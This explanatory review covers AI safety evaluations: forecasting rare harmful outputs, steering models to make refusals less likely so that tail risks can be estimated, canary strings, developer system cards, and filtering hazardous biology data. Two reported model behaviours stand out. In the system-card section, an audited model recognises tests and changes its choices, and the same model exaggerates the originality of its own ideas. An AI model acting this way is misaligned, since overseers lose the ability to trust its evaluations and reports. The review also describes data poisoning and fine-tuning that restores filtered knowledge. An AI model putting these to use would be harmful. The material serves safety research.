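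A model may also do something so rarely that a test of a thousand questions misses it, although millions of users would not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate how often this will happen. They start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for n queries, and each query gets one answer, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

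1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million probability, this comes to 63%.

In practice a few queries often account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast how high the largest probabilities will be. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. They found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive numbers that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of query. If each probability p is converted to the score −log(−log p), this becomes a straight line when plotted against log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

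Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. Ten of them, or one in 100, have a probability of at least one in a million, and the highest probability is one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 to 4 as n rises from 100 to 1,000. By the formula, every further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by two thirds.

| Number of queries n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Forecast for the highest probability |
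|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the developer had taken only one answer per query, the test would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour. Yet among a million similar queries, one is forecast to produce it about once every 15 times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low can make a model seem safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the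 scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling, but a real user would accept many different wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Developers can also use the forecasts to choose which model writes the test queries. On a fixed budget, a cheap model can write many more queries than an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. The forecasts were right in 79% of cases where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

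A forecast based on ten queries depends a lot on luck. It also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will change their questions if the first ones fail. Above all, the developer has to define the behaviour before measuring it, so the method could estimate how often a model will name the author of a text only if someone has thought to test for that.

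### Making a rare answer more common

Checking a single answer to each query can miss rare behavior, but measuring small probabilities by brute force takes a lot of computation, since each query may need thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

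The automatic judge may have flagged some harmless answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged just one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But it flagged answers from OLMo 3 7B for only 18% of the requests, so it probably made mistakes less often than that one-in-10,000 rate.

To reduce the number of samples, the researchers changed the model's internal activity in a way that made it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this altered model and corrected for the change with a weight on each answer:

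estimate = (1/m) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here m is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the altered model's. h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers.

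These estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But small changes in a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for a slightly different one.

The method works only if researchers can make the behaviour more common, which they can do for refusals but not for most skills. When Gross and colleagues tried to push Llama towards rot-13, it often replied in Swahili or Welsh.

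### Canary strings

High benchmark scores can mislead as well as low ones, because the questions often end up on web pages and then in training data. To help prevent this, some researchers put a canary string in their benchmark files, a marker with a long random identifier, usually next to a request not to train on any document that contains it. A developer can search the corpus for the marker and remove those files before pretraining.

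Testers can also use the marker to check a finished model. They switch off web search, give the model the words that normally come before the identifier, and ask it to continue. If the identifier has 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is about one in 3 × 10³⁸, so a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly seen it in training.

A model's ability to reproduce a benchmark's canary string doesn't prove that the model saw the questions. People copy canary strings into papers, forum posts and unrelated files, so the model may have learned the string from one of those. It is still a good reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark until someone has tested the model on new questions.

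A model that cannot complete the marker may still have been trained on the questions. Someone may have reposted the questions without the marker, or the developer may have deleted the marker but kept the rest of the file. The model may also have seen the marker too few times to memorise it. Duan and colleagues found that models could rarely reproduce text they had seen only once.

For many unintended skills, fresh test material is a better safeguard than canary strings. A program can encode new random strings in any cipher, and developers can test author recognition with unpublished texts. Canary strings also do not help developers trace where a skill came from, because ordinary pages in rot-13 or base64 do not contain them.

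### What developers published in 2026

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. They design many of these tests to check for particular dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and the model's behaviour as an agent. Anthropic concluded that the model had capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not to making new ones.

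This approach can work well for a danger that someone has identified. OpenAI tests for skill at cyberattacks, the danger that had worried Amodei. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release.

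Some tests come closer to measuring rare knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the Virology Capabilities Test among its biological evaluations. The test's questions cover problems in laboratory work and require practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. A model could score high because it learned from scarce sources or because it worked out the answers from more general knowledge, and the score alone cannot show which.

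Trials with human experts leave more room for surprises than fixed questions do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, including one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were.

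Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold and doubts that the trials would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar risk among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, namely that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

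Developers also use elicitation. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a version with less safety training, because its refusals were less likely to mask the ability. Outsiders usually cannot test such versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and that Fable, the public version, cannot perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable could mistake a safeguard for a missing skill.

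A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity. The audit found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. Without a good estimate, readers cannot tell whether the tests make the model look more or less capable than it is.

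Developers probably come closest to the way users discovered author recognition when they let people use a model freely before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Some of these results may have surprised the testers, but a launch announcement presents selected successes, much as the first users' reports about Opus 4.7 did.

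Outsiders still cannot tell whether any of these skills was unintended. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic did not disclose the models' training data or training methods.

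## Filtering hazardous data and measuring what the model still knows

Before pretraining, developers can also try to prevent a dangerous skill by removing the text that would teach it. They do this mainly for knowledge that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some kinds of training data contribute far more than others to dangerous capabilities.

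Biology gets the most attention because the possible harm is so great. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain biological weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is also specialised and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a developer can hope to remove it without making the model worse at everything else.

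Removing knowledge after pretraining is much harder. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually hid a skill in their small models and left it easy to restore. This is a particular problem for open-weight models because anyone can download and change their parameters, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

### How a filter works

Examining every document in a corpus closely would take a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues first ran a keyword search to decide which ones needed further checks. The search covered 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous subjects, and the researchers had dropped those that were also common in general biology papers. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the corpus, without checking them further.

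The second stage was a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. Unlike a list of terms, a classifier can use context, such as whether a page gives technical detail or just mentions a disease in the news. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

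Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged documents that are really hazardous is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier therefore flags about a hundred harmless documents for each hazardous one. A second classifier can reduce these false alarms by checking only the flagged documents. The table shows the results for ten million documents, assuming both classifiers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

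| | One classifier | Two in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed, out of 1,000 | 950 | About 900 |
| Harmless documents removed | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |

In practice the second classifier would help less, because both classifiers would tend to make mistakes on the same documents. Losing 1% of a corpus to false alarms can also do more harm than losing a random 1%, because many of the false alarms are ordinary biology and medicine texts, which the developer wants the model to learn from.

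The second check also lets more hazardous documents through. At the same error rates, one classifier would miss about 2,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of 400 million, and adding the second would raise that to about 3,900. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to teach a model a simple response, so a few thousand missed documents might matter.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar problem with false alarms. In a test, its list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, even though hazardous documents made up more than a third of the test set. The list flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining corpus. When the researchers added the classifier and removed only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, they removed 0.94% of the corpus's documents, so most of those the list flagged were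 probably harmless.

A classifier's test score can also be misleading. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers at Anthropic. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. The researchers instead used it to double-check what a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

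The smaller classifier worked better alone. It lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. But that advantage was small, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a more knowledgeable model.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

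O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included more scientific text and more examples of questions and instructions. The researchers compared three main versions:

- The first had no filter.
- The second used only the list of terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase.
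- The third used the same list in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

To measure hazardous knowledge safely, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones. The answers were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone, so the researchers removed those and kept the other 868.

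The researchers also prepared a version of the test that did not show the model the options. They calculated the probability the model gave to each possible answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. This prevents the model from comparing the options and looking for clues.

| Filter | Hazardous subjects, options shown | Hazardous subjects, options hidden | General knowledge |
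|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List of terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance with the options hidden. They did better with the options shown, perhaps because the answers still contained some clues. General knowledge scores hardly changed, and one filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

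The researchers tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on about 99,000 documents containing such questions. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap between them remained, which is good evidence that the filtered model had learned less about the subject being tested.

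O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models also withstood later fine-tuning on hazard-related papers far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text weakened it, but the same training did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge, whereas filtering stops the model from learning most of it.

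Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. The researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had read the abstract of a certain paper. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

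A model with web search could look up some of the information that a filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then find the same information without the model, so the model adds less. They also see an advantage for models that run only on a company's servers, because the company could train one filtered model and give it access to a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users.

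### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. GPT-2 learned some French from short passages in English documents, so a filter that discards only documents mainly about a subject may leave enough text for a model to learn that subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this case as a reason to filter individual tokens.

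The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too weak to have dangerous biological skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. To label tokens, they used about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. This let the labels cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

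Rathi and Radford tested two ways to filter the flagged tokens. In the first, the model could read them as context but did not learn to predict them. In the second, they also replaced each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. The second method was more effective.

To express the effect, the researchers asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

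slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a moderate difference in loss can produce a huge slowdown, and a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less. For example, if loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 1.6 times as high.

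The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The filtered models' free-form answers about health were often incoherent, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because unfiltered models improved quickly with size at predicting medical text, while filtered models improved more slowly. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

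The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers deliberately added more labeling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but this also makes the model worse at other subjects.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models trained with placeholders refused these questions twice as often as unfiltered models, and still answered other questions. Models trained with document filtering had trouble telling medical questions from other questions. The benefit of token filtering was unexpected, since a model that knows nothing about a subject might be worse at recognising which questions to refuse. The researchers suggest that token filtering makes the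 task easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

### Models of proteins and DNA

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, predicts missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model predicts missing words. Developers often publish these models' parameters, so they have relied on filtering the training data to limit what the models learn about viruses.

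For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test measured how closely a model's ranking of mutations by predicted effect matched the ranking from laboratory experiments. The table shows how much the correlation between the two rankings improved from the smallest model to the largest.

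| Proteins | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As model size increased, the filtered models improved as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. The effect of filtering therefore grew with size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

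However, fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost was less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had the data. Most data on viral proteins is public, but a good collection of hazardous text may be harder to assemble. This suggests that filtering protects best when the removed data is hard to replace.

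Research on Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, supports the same conclusion. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well this exclusion holds up after fine-tuning. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, they found that fine-tuning on viral data partly restored the abilities of concern. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is hard to say what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

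In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how far restored knowledge generalizes. After fine-tuning on some viruses, Evo 2 also became good at predicting the sequences of closely related species that the researchers had held back. The improvement was much smaller for more distant relatives, and not significant in one of the two cases.

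Wei and colleagues also found traces of relevant knowledge in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They could use its internal activity to predict the effects of mutations in viruses about as well as a protein model trained on unfiltered data could. But the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.16 with laboratory results. The same method gave about two thirds of that correlation with a general language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, so only part of the result depends on what Evo 2 had learned about biology. The researchers describe Evo 2's current abilities as limited and not readily usable for harm.

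### What developers disclose

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model whose embeddings contained traces of Chinese spam. In one sentence, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card's description of the training data does not include how the filters worked, how much text they removed or how many mistakes they made.

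OpenAI gave more detail about its tests of the finished model. It fine-tuned the larger version as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" level of biological and chemical risk. It also found that on most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. These results help in judging the risk of the release, but they don't show what the filter contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

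Other developers have also said little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves detectors tailored to individual harms to future work.

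### Whether a model can rebuild what was removed

The main objection to filtering is that a model may be able to work out a hazardous skill from related but harmless text, much as Misra and Mahowald's small models partly learned a rare English construction from related phrases. A biology filter cannot remove all such text without removing most of biology and chemistry.

The results from filtered models do not support the strongest version of this objection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* learned general science but scored near chance on hazardous subjects when the answer options were hidden. Rathi and Radford's models kept most of their biology knowledge but failed medical exams. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models could not easily infer the missing knowledge from the viruses that remained.

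But these models had mostly lost facts and statistical patterns, which are hard to deduce. If the training data doesn't include which mutation appeared in a certain experiment, a model can't work it out from a textbook. Planning an experiment or finding out why one failed depends more on general methods, which a model can learn from many harmless sources. Ruis and colleagues similarly found that their models relied on separate documents for each fact but on shared ones for calculations. Filtering is therefore likely to be better at removing factual knowledge than skills that depend on reasoning.

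Some direct evidence also supports the objection. Further training on permitted, non-viral data restored part of the filtered protein models' ability to predict mutations in viruses, though they still performed worse than unfiltered models given the same training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise argues that safe data can support a harmful task, and disputes that missing information alone explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted fine-tuning.

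In these experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but none of the models trained for the comparisons had more than 7 billion parameters or had learned to reason at length. Leading models in 2026 can reason through many steps and search for missing facts, so they may be much better at combining harmless knowledge, which could make filtering less effective. A more informative test would compare two such models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, on problems that no single document answers.
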